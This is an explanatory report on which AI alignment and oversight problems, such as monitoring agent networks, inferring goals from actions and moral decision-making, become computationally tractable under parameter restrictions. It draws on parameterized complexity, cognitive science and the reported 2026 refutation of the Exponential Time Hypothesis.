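# Which AI alignment and oversight problems become computationally tractable under structural restrictions

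## Tractable, intractable and tractable under a restriction

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and oversight means checking whether they do. Much of both consists of solving computational problems, such as working out which goal explains a person's actions, which part of a neural network produces a behaviour, or whether any input makes a network do something dangerous. Computational complexity theory studies how the effort of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. For many alignment and oversight problems in their general form, that effort almost certainly grows too fast for any computer to solve large cases. But the general form covers every conceivable person, network and environment, and the cases that matter may be simpler. A person's values might depend on a few features, or a network might have few layers. The question is which problems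 become feasible when the number of features, layers or a similar quantity is small, and which remain infeasible.

In a hypothetical oversight task, a company runs 1,000 AI agents, some pairs of which exchange messages, and its safety team can closely monitor only ten. The team wants to know whether it can choose the ten so that at least one agent in every pair that exchanges messages is monitored. Testing all of the roughly 2.6 × 10^23 possible groups would take a computer some eight million years at a billion groups a second, and doubling the number of agents would multiply the number of groups by about a thousand. Yet a short program can answer the question in about a million steps, because the team monitors so few agents. If the team instead wants every agent to be monitored or in direct contact with a monitored agent, nobody knows a comparable shortcut, and there is good evidence that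 none exists.

### Polynomial time, reductions and NP-hardness

*Exploring Viable Algorithmic Options for Learning from Demonstration (LfD)* (Wareham, 2022) defines tractability for machine learning tasks in the standard way, by running time. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that for some fixed number c, the algorithm never takes more than n^c steps on an input of size n. If an algorithm takes n^2 steps, doubling the input quadruples the time. If it takes 2^n steps, adding a single element to the input doubles the time, and an input of 100 elements is already infeasible.

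Theorists use reductions to show that a problem is intractable. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would therefore give a fast algorithm for A, so if A has no fast algorithm, B has none either.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The monitoring task is in NP, since checking one group of ten is easy. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. The textbook example of an NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses with at most three variables each, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. A polynomial-time algorithm for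 any NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, written P ≠ NP, has not been proved.

Some alignment problems lie above NP. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions with two nested quantifiers, such as whether some plan succeeds against every possible response. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example of its hardest problems is deciding who wins a long two-player game. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every input, even with unlimited time. The classic example is deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts.

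All of these results concern the worst case. Wareham notes that many machine learning tasks are NP-hard, yet heuristic algorithms solve them very well in practice. The usual explanation is that real data sets obey restrictions that the hardest inputs violate. Parameterized complexity theory is a way to find out which restrictions are enough to make a task tractable.

### Confining the explosion to one small number

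A parameter is a measurable feature of a problem instance other than its overall size, such as the number of agents the team may monitor. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) for a parameter k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where n is the input size, f is any computable function, and c is a constant that does not depend on k. The function f can be steeply exponential, but k does not affect the exponent of n, so for small k the algorithm behaves like an ordinary polynomial-time one. With a running time of n^k, by contrast, each extra unit of k multiplies the running time by n.

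The monitoring task is known in graph theory as Vertex Cover, and a search tree solves it. The search picks any channel with no monitored agent on either end. At least one of the channel's two agents has to join the group, so the search tries each in turn. Either choice fills one of the ten places, and the search then branches again on another uncovered channel. After ten choices, a branch has either covered every channel or failed, and if every branch fails, no group of ten can cover them all. The tree has at most 2^10 = 1,024 complete branches. At about one step per agent for each branch, the search takes around a million steps. The n^k method, which tries ten agents in every possible order, would take 1,000^10 = 10^30. With a million agents instead of a thousand, the search tree takes a thousand times longer and the n^k method 10^30 times longer.

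Once a problem is known to be FPT, researchers tend to compete to reduce f(k). Flum and Grohe's *Parameterized Complexity and Subexponential Time* gives a bound for Vertex Cover of 2^k times the size of the graph. Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh's *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis* reports that the fastest algorithm at the time had reduced 2^k to 1.2738^k. For a budget of 50 agents, this lowers the factor from about 10^15 to about 180,000. For some problems, however, the same survey points out that f(k) is a tower of exponentials, which makes fixed-parameter tractability a purely theoretical property. Calling a problem FPT therefore describes only the form of its running time, and judging whether it can be solved in practice also requires checking f and the values that k usually takes.

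The team's alternative requirement, that every agent be monitored or in direct contact with a monitored agent, is the problem Dominating Set. If an agent does not yet meet this requirement, either it or one of its contacts must be added to the monitored group. An agent may have 999 contacts, so the search tree can branch up to 1,000 ways at each level instead of two, and its size can return to n^k. If no agent has more than d contacts, the tree branches at most d + 1 ways at each level and has at most (d + 1)^k ends. With three contacts per agent and a budget of ten, that is 4^10, again about a million. Dominating Set is fixed-parameter tractable when k and d are both small, but nobody has found a fixed-parameter algorithm for k alone.

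### Evidence that a parameter does not help

Failure to find an algorithm is weak evidence that none exists, so parameterized complexity has its own counterpart of NP-hardness. It is based on Clique, the problem of finding k agents who all exchange messages with one another. The obvious method tries all groups of k in n^O(k) time (the O hides a constant factor). The field's founding conjecture is that no algorithm solves Clique in f(k) · n^c time. The theory needs such a conjecture because P ≠ NP alone is not enough to support it. The lecture slides *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* call the Clique conjecture the "Engineers' Hypothesis". They also give a "Theorists' Hypothesis", about whether a nondeterministic machine, one that may guess, can halt within k steps. The two hypotheses are equivalent because both problems are complete for the class W[1], and the conjecture is usually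 written FPT ≠ W[1].

A problem is W[1]-hard for a parameter if every problem in W[1] reduces to it by a parameterized reduction, which must keep the new parameter below some function of the old one, whatever the size of the input. An ordinary polynomial-time reduction may not meet this condition. For example, Independent Set asks for k agents with no channels among them. A group of agents covers every channel exactly when no two of the agents left out exchange messages, so finding k such agents is the same as finding a vertex cover of n − k agents. This is a valid polynomial-time reduction, but with 1,000 agents it turns a parameter of 10 into a parameter of 990. It therefore does not show that Vertex Cover is W[1]-hard, and Vertex Cover is in fact FPT, although Independent Set is W[1]-complete.

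The classes W[2], W[3] and so on lie above W[1]. Lokshtanov and colleagues place all of them between FPT and XP, the class of problems solvable in n^g(k) time for some function g. Dominating Set with parameter k is complete for W[2] and therefore W[1]-hard, so the dependence on k in the exponent of its n^k running time is very likely unavoidable.

If a problem is still NP-hard when the parameter k is fixed at some constant, it has no f(k) · n^c algorithm unless P = NP, because such an algorithm would run in polynomial time for that k. Dominating Set, for example, is NP-hard even on graphs where no vertex has more than three neighbors, so bounding the maximum degree d is not enough to make it tractable. This argument requires no assumption about W[1].

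### Intractability maps

For Dominating Set, then, a small k is not enough, a small d is not enough, and both together are. A table that records such verdicts for every combination of parameters is an intractability map. Four parameters have 15 non-empty combinations and ten parameters have 1,023, so proving each verdict separately would be tedious. Two rules do most of the work:

- If a problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a set of parameters, it is so for every larger set that contains them. An algorithm that is fast whenever A and B are small does not slow down because C happens to be small as well.
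- If a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable for a set of parameters, it is not so for any smaller set inside it. When keeping A, C and D all small does not help, keeping only A small cannot help either.

Wareham illustrates them with an invented problem that has parameters A, B, C and D. The problem has been proved intractable for A, C and D together, intractable for B and C together, and tractable for A and B together. The resulting map is below, with the three proved entries marked.

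| Small parameters | Neither C nor D | C | D | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | NP-hard | intractable | intractable | intractable |
| A | intractable | intractable | intractable | intractable (proved) |
| B | intractable | intractable (proved) | open | open |
| A and B | tractable (proved) | tractable | tractable | tractable |

Three proofs settle 13 of the 15 combinations. Given the rules, proving hardness for the largest possible sets of parameters and tractability for the smallest keeps the number of proofs small. It also helps to prove the first NP-hardness result by a reduction from a problem such as Dominating Set, since the same construction often yields the parameterized results.

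Researchers draw such maps either to learn where a problem's difficulty comes from, in which case they include every aspect of the input and output as a parameter, whatever its size, or to find a usable algorithm, in which case they should include only quantities that are small in the instances at hand. A tractability result doesn't help in practice if its parameter is always large. Cognitive scientists have also used the method to ask how minds could cope with problems that are intractable in general.

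### Costs other than running time

An overseer can be limited by the number of questions, samples or demonstrations a method needs as well as by computing time, and the two need not rise and fall together. Before the safety team can compute a vertex cover, for example, it has to know which agents exchange messages with each other. If it learns this by inspecting pairs of agents one at a time, it has 499,500 pairs to inspect. If a person has one of a million possible goals, twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it, provided that each question halves the remaining candidates. Finding such questions, however, may be computationally very hard.

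Communication can be the bottleneck even when computation is easy and data is plentiful. Suppose two companies each hold a log of n bits and want to know whether the logs are identical. Comparing the logs is trivial once they are in one place. But any procedure that never errs must, in the worst case, send about n bits between the companies. A procedure that tolerates a tiny chance of error needs only a short random fingerprint of each log. With many agents and people, communication may be the main constraint.

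A restriction can reduce one of these requirements without reducing the others. A hundred demonstrations can be enough to learn a reward even if the learning problem is NP-hard. A fast algorithm may need more answers from a human judge than any judge would give. In this report, "tractable" used alone refers to computation.

### What hardness claims rest on since October 2026

If P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but this does not settle how slow the best algorithm must be. As Lokshtanov and colleagues observe, P ≠ NP is compatible with an algorithm for 3-SAT that takes n^(log n) steps, which would be surprisingly fast. For sharper bounds, theorists relied for a quarter of a century on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH was the assumption that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT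 on n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Reductions extended this bound to many other problems, often implying that the best known algorithm was close to the best possible.

ETH is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-found algorithm that beats it, and Anthropic soon released another. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog that he shares with Bill Gasarch, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. For n variables, m clauses and any fixed maximum clause length, it is

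(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows almost as fast as n, but its ratio to n shrinks towards zero, so it eventually drops below cn for every positive constant c. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. A version for the proof checker Lean proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the idea behind the main text of OpenAI's paper. The number of solutions is a sum over all assignments, where each assignment contributes 1 if it satisfies every clause and 0 otherwise. A parameter T gradually swaps variables inside clauses. At T = 0 the formula is the original one. At certain other values of T, it splits into groups of variables with almost no clauses in common, and counting group by group takes much less computation. The total is a polynomial in T, so enough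 values and slopes at these easier settings determine its value at T = 0.

Their example has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3", which five of the eight settings obey. Replace switch 2 in the second rule by (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, and the total becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the rules share no switch, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Following the slope of −2 back to T = 0 recovers the 5. (The best bound comes from a different technique, which contracts networks of small tables.)

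The algorithm will never be useful in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the original paper's settings to calculate when the algorithm stops being a plain exhaustive search. For the version that attains the bound above, this happens only beyond 2^131071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. Dias and Lima calculated when the proved running time falls below 2^n. For formulas with at most a few clauses per variable, this takes more than 2^(10^9) variables and clauses in total. Anthropic's algorithm has more room for improvement. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) cut the size at which it overtakes the best earlier methods from about 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420, but only for counting solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables. For 3-SAT in general, he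 estimates that the crossover is at 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables.

The new algorithms do matter for theory because they affect exact lower bounds on running time, including some for verifying neural networks. A few of these bounds are now known to be false. ETH implied that no algorithm solves Vertex Cover with a subexponential dependence on k, meaning a factor of 2^o(k) instead of 2^k. Flum and Grohe show that such an algorithm exists if and only if FPT equals M[1], a class built from satisfiability problems with clauses of fixed length. By the equivalences in Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, the new algorithms imply that the two classes are equal, so a subexponential algorithm for Vertex Cover exists. Because it is derived through 3-SAT, it is as impractical as the new algorithms.

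Other bounds have lost their support but have not been disproved. ETH implied that Clique has no f(k) · n^o(k) algorithm, which would make exhaustive search essentially optimal. Whether such an algorithm exists is now an open question, and Computational Complexity states that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies problems that the new algorithms do not obviously speed up. Most of them require the chosen set to be connected, as if the monitored agents had to form a single linked network. The natural way to write connectivity as a formula needs on the order of n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n cancels the speedup.

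Many of the lower bounds that relied on ETH can be recovered in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990, which holds that no satisfiability algorithm runs in 2^(L^(1−ε)) time on formulas of length L, for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict SH, because they reduce the exponent by a factor smaller than any fixed power of L. Under SH, Vertex Cover has no algorithm with a factor of, for example, 2^(k^0.99) in its running time, whereas ETH would have ruled out every factor of 2^o(k). Molter recovers several other bounds by assuming only that FPT ≠ W[1].

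NP-hardness results still hold because they do not depend on ETH. The new algorithms also do not help with every NP-hard problem. According to Computational Complexity, they do not improve on known algorithms for Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating those problems into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

W[1]-hardness results also stand, although the refutation came closer to overturning them. The classes nest as FPT ⊆ M[1] ⊆ W[1] ⊆ M[2]. The new algorithms handle clauses of every fixed length, which makes M[1] equal to FPT. An equally fast algorithm for clauses of unlimited length would make M[2], and therefore W[1], equal to FPT as well, but Brunner and colleagues note that even a much smaller speed-up for such formulas remains open. A faster algorithm for a W[1]-hard problem does not necessarily threaten the theory either. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*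 (2026) gives a method for finding cliques in hypergraphs, where one link can join several points, in time n^((1−ε)k) for a small constant ε. This is faster than exhaustive search and refutes another popular conjecture, but k is still in the exponent.

ETH implied that FPT and W[1] differ, so its refutation removes one reason for believing that they do. The same autumn also brought faster algorithms than theorists had thought possible for two other standard problems, which Gasarch discusses in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He trusts P ≠ NP more than the refuted conjectures because a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for everything in NP, whereas no theorem of comparable reach supported the other conjectures. By that standard, FPT ≠ W[1] is better supported than ETH was, because the k-step halting problem is complete for W[1],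 so a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in W[1]. FPT ≠ W[1] is still a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. Bottesch (2018), in *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, shows that it implies P ≠ NP, with no known implication in the other direction, and gives evidence that separating FPT from W[1] would be considerably harder than separating P from NP. A proof of W[1]-hardness is thus good evidence that a restriction will not help, and a proof that the problem stays NP-hard with the parameter held constant is stronger evidence.

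## How minds might solve problems that are intractable in general

Many of the best models of human thought describe it as solving NP-hard problems. Yet people recognize a half-hidden object, work out why a friend is upset or plan a day of errands in seconds, seemingly by picking one answer out of an astronomical number. Either the models are wrong, or everyday situations have some structure that makes the problems easier than their general form. Cognitive scientists have developed a method for testing which explanation is right.

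Van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Cognition and Intractability*, illustrate the puzzle with a pizzeria customer who can combine any of 30 toppings and wants the combination she likes best. There are more than a billion combinations, so a brain that evaluated 100 per second would need four months to check them all. With 40 toppings, it would need three and a half centuries. If each combination can have any value at all, only a complete search is sure to find the best one.

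Real preferences have more structure than that. If the value of a pizza is the sum of the values of its toppings, the customer can consider the toppings one at a time and take each one she likes, which needs only 30 steps. But this model is too simple, since she may like pineapple and like olives but hate them together. Adding a value for each pair of toppings fixes this but makes the choice NP-hard again. A useful restriction has to make the problem tractable while still describing the person's preferences.

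More serious models also require solving intractable problems. Bayesian models treat vision, language and reasoning as inference from uncertain evidence, and many of them require finding the most probable explanation of a set of observations, which is NP-hard. Models of how people reason about each other's beliefs can be harder still. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2016) proves that one such model is PSPACE-complete.

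### The tractable cognition thesis

Van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, examines the claim that computational tractability limits what human minds can do. The argument for it has four steps:

1. A cognitive capacity is a function that pairs each input (a scene, a sentence, a list of symptoms) with an output (an object, a meaning, a diagnosis). The neuroscientist David Marr called this the computational level of description, as distinct from the algorithm that computes the function and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm.
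2. The brain computes this function with limited resources, usually within seconds or minutes.
3. If a function is intractable, no algorithm can compute it in a realistic time for all inputs of even moderate size.
4. A theory that describes a capacity by an intractable function has therefore described it wrongly.

The differences between brains and ordinary computers give little reason to doubt the third step. Parallel processing only divides the time by the number of processors. If each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons could evaluate pizzas on its own, the customer could handle about 36 more toppings in the same time. According to *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014), no known model of physical computation, including quantum computing, solves NP-hard problems in polynomial time, and researchers' claims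 that soap bubbles and folding proteins do so have not held up.

The same paper equates NP-hardness with exponential running time. This is false for 3-SAT, as the algorithms of October 2026 demonstrate. The thesis requires only the weaker claim that running time grows faster than any polynomial.

If the thesis is true, it gives psychologists a way to choose between theories. Any finite set of observations fits many different functions, so experiments alone cannot determine which one a person computes. Requiring tractability rules out some candidates before anyone runs an experiment.

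The thesis has two versions, with different definitions of tractable. Under the P-cognition thesis, people can compute only polynomial-time functions. Van Rooij suggests that this may be too strict, because people could compute an NP-hard function quickly if some parameter were small in every input they met. She proposes instead the FPT-cognition thesis, under which a capacity must be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. This allows more functions, but anyone who relies on it also has to show that the parameters are small. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a survey of work on categorization, language and social reasoning, reports several cases in which the polynomial-time version fails and the fixed-parameter version succeeds.

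Both versions state only a minimum requirement. At 100 steps per second, an algorithm that takes n^2 steps needs 2.8 hours for an input of 1,000 elements, so even a polynomial-time algorithm can be far too slow to be the one a brain uses.

### Finding the restriction

The research procedure extends *rational analysis*, which the psychologist John Anderson introduced in 1990. A researcher specifies a person's goals and environment, makes minimal assumptions about computational limits, derives the optimal behavior and compares it with data. Many of Anderson's successors left out the computational limits. In their 2014 paper, van Rooij and colleagues put them back by adding four steps:

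1. Check whether the function derived in this way is intractable.
2. If it is, propose bounds on some of its parameters that describe normal conditions.
3. Prove whether the function is tractable within those bounds.
4. If no plausible bounds make it tractable, go back and change the model.

The proofs fill in an intractability map. *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models* (van Rooij, Evans and colleagues) applies this approach to a model of how people draw analogies.

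*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) gives the example of finding the most probable explanation for a set of observations. A person's knowledge forms a network in which two variables are linked if one directly depends on the other. The network's treewidth measures how far it is from being a tree, and tends to be low when most links are local. If every variable is either observed or part of the explanation, finding the best explanation exactly takes on the order of c^t · n steps, where n is the number of variables, c the number of values each can take and t the treewidth. For a doctor who reasons about 1,000 symptoms and diseases, each present or absent, this is about 32,000 steps at treewidth 5 and 10^18 at treewidth 50.

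### Whether approximation is enough

Kwisthout and colleagues argue that even approximating the most probable explanation is intractable in general. Many Bayesian modelers instead account for how people cope by assuming that they only approximate the best explanation, and that this is easy. But finding an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum is NP-hard. So is finding one whose probability is at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1, even 1%. Modelers whose approximation algorithms run quickly have tested them on a limited range of inputs, and their success shows only that the problem is tractable for those inputs.

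*Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* (Kwisthout and van Rooij, 2013) points out that "approximate" can also mean several things, and that success in one sense does not guarantee success in another. A doctor's diagnosis could be almost as probable as the best one. It could share most of its diseases with the best one, even if it is much less probable. Or it could come from a procedure that usually finds the best diagnosis but sometimes fails.

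For many NP-hard problems, guaranteeing an answer that differs from the best one in only a fixed number of places is essentially as hard as finding the best one. Suppose a fast method always came within three errors of the best answer to a problem with 100 yes-or-no entries. Only 166,751 answers differ from a given one in at most three places, so a computer could check them all and keep the best. For any fixed number of errors, the number of answers to check grows only polynomially with the number of entries, so the method could be used to find the best answer quickly. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, conclude that, unless P = NP, no such method exists for NP-hard problems where the best of a small set of similar answers is easy to recognize.

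Approximation does make other problems easier. The knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit, is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any chosen margin of the best value, such as 1%. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* adds that, under reasonable assumptions, some probability distributions are easy to sample from even though their probabilities are hard to calculate. A mind that works by sampling could therefore do things that a mind that calculates exactly could not. Approximation can be part of the answer, but its proponents have to prove that it works for the problem at hand.

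Kwisthout and van Rooij work through a case in which approximation and restriction are both necessary. Some variables in a network may be neither observed nor part of the explanation, and the best explanation can depend on their values. The task is to find the explanation that is best for the most settings of these variables. A simple algorithm picks a setting at random, finds the best explanation for it, repeats this several times and returns the explanation it found most often.

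If one explanation wins in 90% of settings, a standard bound shows that 15 samples are enough to identify it with less than a 1% chance of error. If it wins in only 51%, the same bound gives about 23,000 samples, and for still narrower margins the number can grow exponentially with the number of hidden variables. The algorithm is tractable if one explanation wins by a wide margin, the treewidth is low and each variable has few possible values.

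The evidence that human knowledge meets these conditions is indirect. Limiting treewidth keeps a learning algorithm from fitting the noise in its data, and people may avoid overfitting in a similar way. Theoretical arguments support the clear-winner condition, but Kwisthout and van Rooij knew of no study that had confirmed it. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that researchers know less about which restrictions make approximate inference tractable than about which ones make exact inference tractable.

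### "As if" models and heuristics

The cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford argue that intractability is no objection to a rational model, because the model need not describe a calculation that people actually perform. A bird's wing comes close to the best aerodynamic design although the bird calculates nothing. People may similarly behave *as if* they had calculated the best choice.

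In the 2014 paper, van Rooij and colleagues consider five possible meanings of this phrase and argue that none removes the problem. If the calculation is merely unconscious, it is still an algorithm, and NP-hardness limits all algorithms. If evolution worked out the answers in advance, the brain would need a stored answer for every input, yet people understand sentences that nobody has spoken before. If "as if" means approximately, the difficulties with approximation return. The remaining possibility is that people use heuristics, simple rules that often, but not always, give the right answer.

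A heuristic for an NP-hard function computes a different function. A psychologist who describes a capacity with the original function and explains it with the heuristic therefore makes incompatible predictions wherever the two functions differ. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham show that they differ on infinitely many inputs. If the heuristic made only finitely many errors, combining it with a table of the correct answers for those inputs would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

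This result is weaker than it sounds, because infinitely many errors can be a tiny share of all inputs, and people may never encounter them. If they never do, the capacity is the original function restricted to the inputs people encounter. The psychologist then has to say which inputs those are and why the heuristic works on them.

Settling for a good-enough answer does not guarantee tractability either. In 3-SAT, satisfying only a target number of clauses is still NP-hard, and, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can even decide whether all the clauses can be satisfied at once better than a coin toss by a fixed margin. Restricting the input helps more for this problem, because if each clause has at most two variables, that question can be answered exactly in polynomial time.

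Van Rooij and colleagues accept one version of the "as if" claim, in which people compute only a restricted function but, within a normal range of situations, behave as if they computed the general one. A cognitive capacity may have such a range, just as birds fly well in ordinary weather and badly in an extreme storm. Outside that range, people's performance should get worse, which an experiment can test.

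### Leaving the hard part to evolution

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues propose that the mind has an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics, each suited to certain environments, and that it uses another simple rule to choose among them. Each heuristic is easy to apply, but having the right heuristics and using each in the right environment is difficult.

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2019) treats human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. A resource-rational person weighs the quality of a decision against the computation needed to reach it, and may be right to stop thinking early. Critics such as Gigerenzer object that this makes the optimization harder, since the best trade-off is difficult to find. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people rarely have to find it, because evolution has supplied good decision mechanisms for most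 situations. A third group of researchers holds that the mind consists entirely of specialized modules, each of which evolved and uses little information.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, asked how hard that design problem is. In their formal version, the input lists the situations an organism faces, how it perceives them, what actions it can take and how good each action is in each situation. The task is to find a mind of the permitted type whose actions reach a given average quality, anywhere from barely adequate to optimal. They proved this task is NP-hard for toolboxes, modular minds and resource-rational minds.

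A mind that always maximizes expected utility is easier to design. A short program that tries every action and picks the best works in any environment, but it takes far too long to run. In the three rival theories, thinking is easy because the hard computation happens when the mind is designed. Random mutation does not let evolution avoid this computation, because under standard assumptions randomized search cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time either.

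The proof shows that no efficient process finds a good design for every possible environment. Evolution only had to succeed in the environments that existed on Earth, which may have been unusually favorable. The result therefore does not rule out that an adaptive toolbox evolved, but it does show that an appeal to evolution is not yet an explanation. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" in some way to both evolution and thought. This again raises the fixed-parameter question of which features of the environment make it so.

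### Typical inputs and convenient parameters

One objection to the thesis is that NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, which may never occur in daily life. Defenders of the fixed-parameter version can accept this, since they aim to describe the inputs that do occur. The objection still has some force, because everyday inputs could be easy for reasons that no small parameter captures. For example, they might come from a probability distribution that rarely produces hard cases.

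Complexity classes are also a poor guide to what people find difficult. Kardeş and DeDeo (2025), in *Explaining Necessary Truths*, give a logic puzzle with four true-or-false variables and six clauses. A person could check all 16 possible answers on paper, but the solution is far from obvious, and exponential growth cannot explain the difficulty at this size. *Tractability and the computational mind* reports a case of social reasoning in which the difficulty for people does not match the computational complexity. Neither example refutes the thesis, which limits what people can compute on large inputs and does not predict how hard a small puzzle will feel.

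A more serious worry is that researchers can choose the parameters after the fact. Any computable problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter is the size of the input, and a long enough list of parameters will usually contain some set that makes the problem tractable. A theorist who then declares those parameters small has explained nothing. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham use the term "shell game" for a similar move, in which a theory is restricted to the inputs its heuristic handles well.

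Kwisthout and van Rooij try to prevent this by setting conditions for claiming that approximation makes a model tractable. The modeler must define the kind of approximation, name the parameters that are supposedly limited in real situations, prove that limiting them makes the approximation tractable, and give evidence that they are limited in those situations. The proofs are now common, but the evidence is often as indirect as in their own example. The best evidence would come from raising one parameter at a time in experiments and checking whether people start to fail when it exceeds the proposed limit.

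### Which moral theories require intractable computations

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies the same analysis to problems posed by three families of moral theory. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes, deontologists by whether they conform to duties and rules, and virtue ethicists by the character they express, which Stenseke models as learned from experience. He found that most of the problems are intractable in all three families, and that some are undecidable.

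The table lists the sources of difficulty he identifies, with examples of restrictions that remove some of that difficulty. The restrictions follow from standard results in complexity theory.

| Moral theory | Sources of intractability | Restrictions that help |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Many possible plans; uncertain causes; changing and partly hidden environments | Values that simply add up over independent choices; causal networks of low treewidth; a fully visible environment with a manageable list of states |
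| Deontology | Very general rules; other people's strategies; logical inference; the meaning of moral terms | Rules that consist of clauses with at most two yes-or-no variables |
| Virtue ethics | Learning from experience | A simple pattern to learn, such as "act whenever these features are all present" |

These restrictions may leave out what makes a moral problem difficult. If the value of each good deed is independent of the others, a consequentialist can easily choose among deeds by adding up their values. But food aid may do little good without transport, and two charities may duplicate each other's work.

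Whether an approximate solution is acceptable can be a moral question. An aid agency that wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget faces a knapsack problem if its projects are independent, so it can quickly find a plan within 1% of the best. A consequentialist might accept that shortfall to get a timely decision, but someone who regards a duty as absolute could not accept a plan that breaks it in 1% of cases. Stenseke focuses on exact solutions because the moral ideals prescribe them. He also sees advantages in hybrid approaches that combine rules with attention to outcomes.

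Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That conclusion follows if "perfect" means finding the right action in every situation a theory covers, a standard that people do not meet either, but it does not rule out a machine that acts well in a hospital or on a road, where situations are more limited. He also proposes a Moral Tractability Thesis, which applies tractability to human morality. If moral thinking has the same computational limits as other thinking, a moral theory cannot reasonably require its followers to solve problems beyond those limits.

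## Inferring a person's goal from their actions

To help someone, an AI assistant has to work out what that person is trying to do, often from behavior alone. People do this for one another easily. If a woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs the other way, a passer-by may guess that she has changed her mind or had an errand to finish first. Psychologists have modeled such guesses as Bayesian inference. This inference is intractable in general, for machines as well as for people, so both depend on restrictions that make it easier.

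### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assume that observers expect others to plan rationally, which means choosing efficient actions for their goals. Planning leads from a goal to actions, and the observer reverses it with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

For each candidate goal, the observer multiplies the goal's probability before the person did anything by the probability that someone with that goal would act as observed. The observer then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

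The probability of the actions comes from a planning model, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and their effects and costs. People do not always choose the best action, so the model makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(−β × cost), where cost is the total cost of reaching the goal if the person starts with that action. If β is zero, people act at random, and if it is large, they almost always take the lowest-cost route.

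Suppose a woman is walking through a grid of streets, with a café four blocks east of her and a library four blocks east and two blocks north. Both goals are equally likely at first, each block costs 1, and β is 1. At every crossing she can go in any of four directions, and each step makes the remaining route one block shorter or one block longer. A step that shortens the route is therefore e^2, or about 7.4, times as likely as one that lengthens it. If she is going to the café, only a step east shortens the route, so she goes east with a probability of 71% and north with a probability of 10%. If she is going to the library, steps east and north both shorten it, so each has a probability of 44%.

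| Steps observed | Café | Library |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| East | 62% | 38% |
| East, east | 72% | 28% |
| East, east, north | 36% | 64% |
| East, east, north, north | 7% | 93% |

The first two steps lie on a shortest route to either place, but the fact that the person hasn't turned north is evidence for the café, because someone going to the library might well have done so by then.

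### Agreement with human observers

Baker and colleagues tested three versions of the model. In the first, the person has a single fixed goal. In the second, the goal can change along the way. In the third, the person may have a subgoal to reach first. They also tested a simple heuristic that uses only the person's latest step and picks whatever goal lies in that direction.

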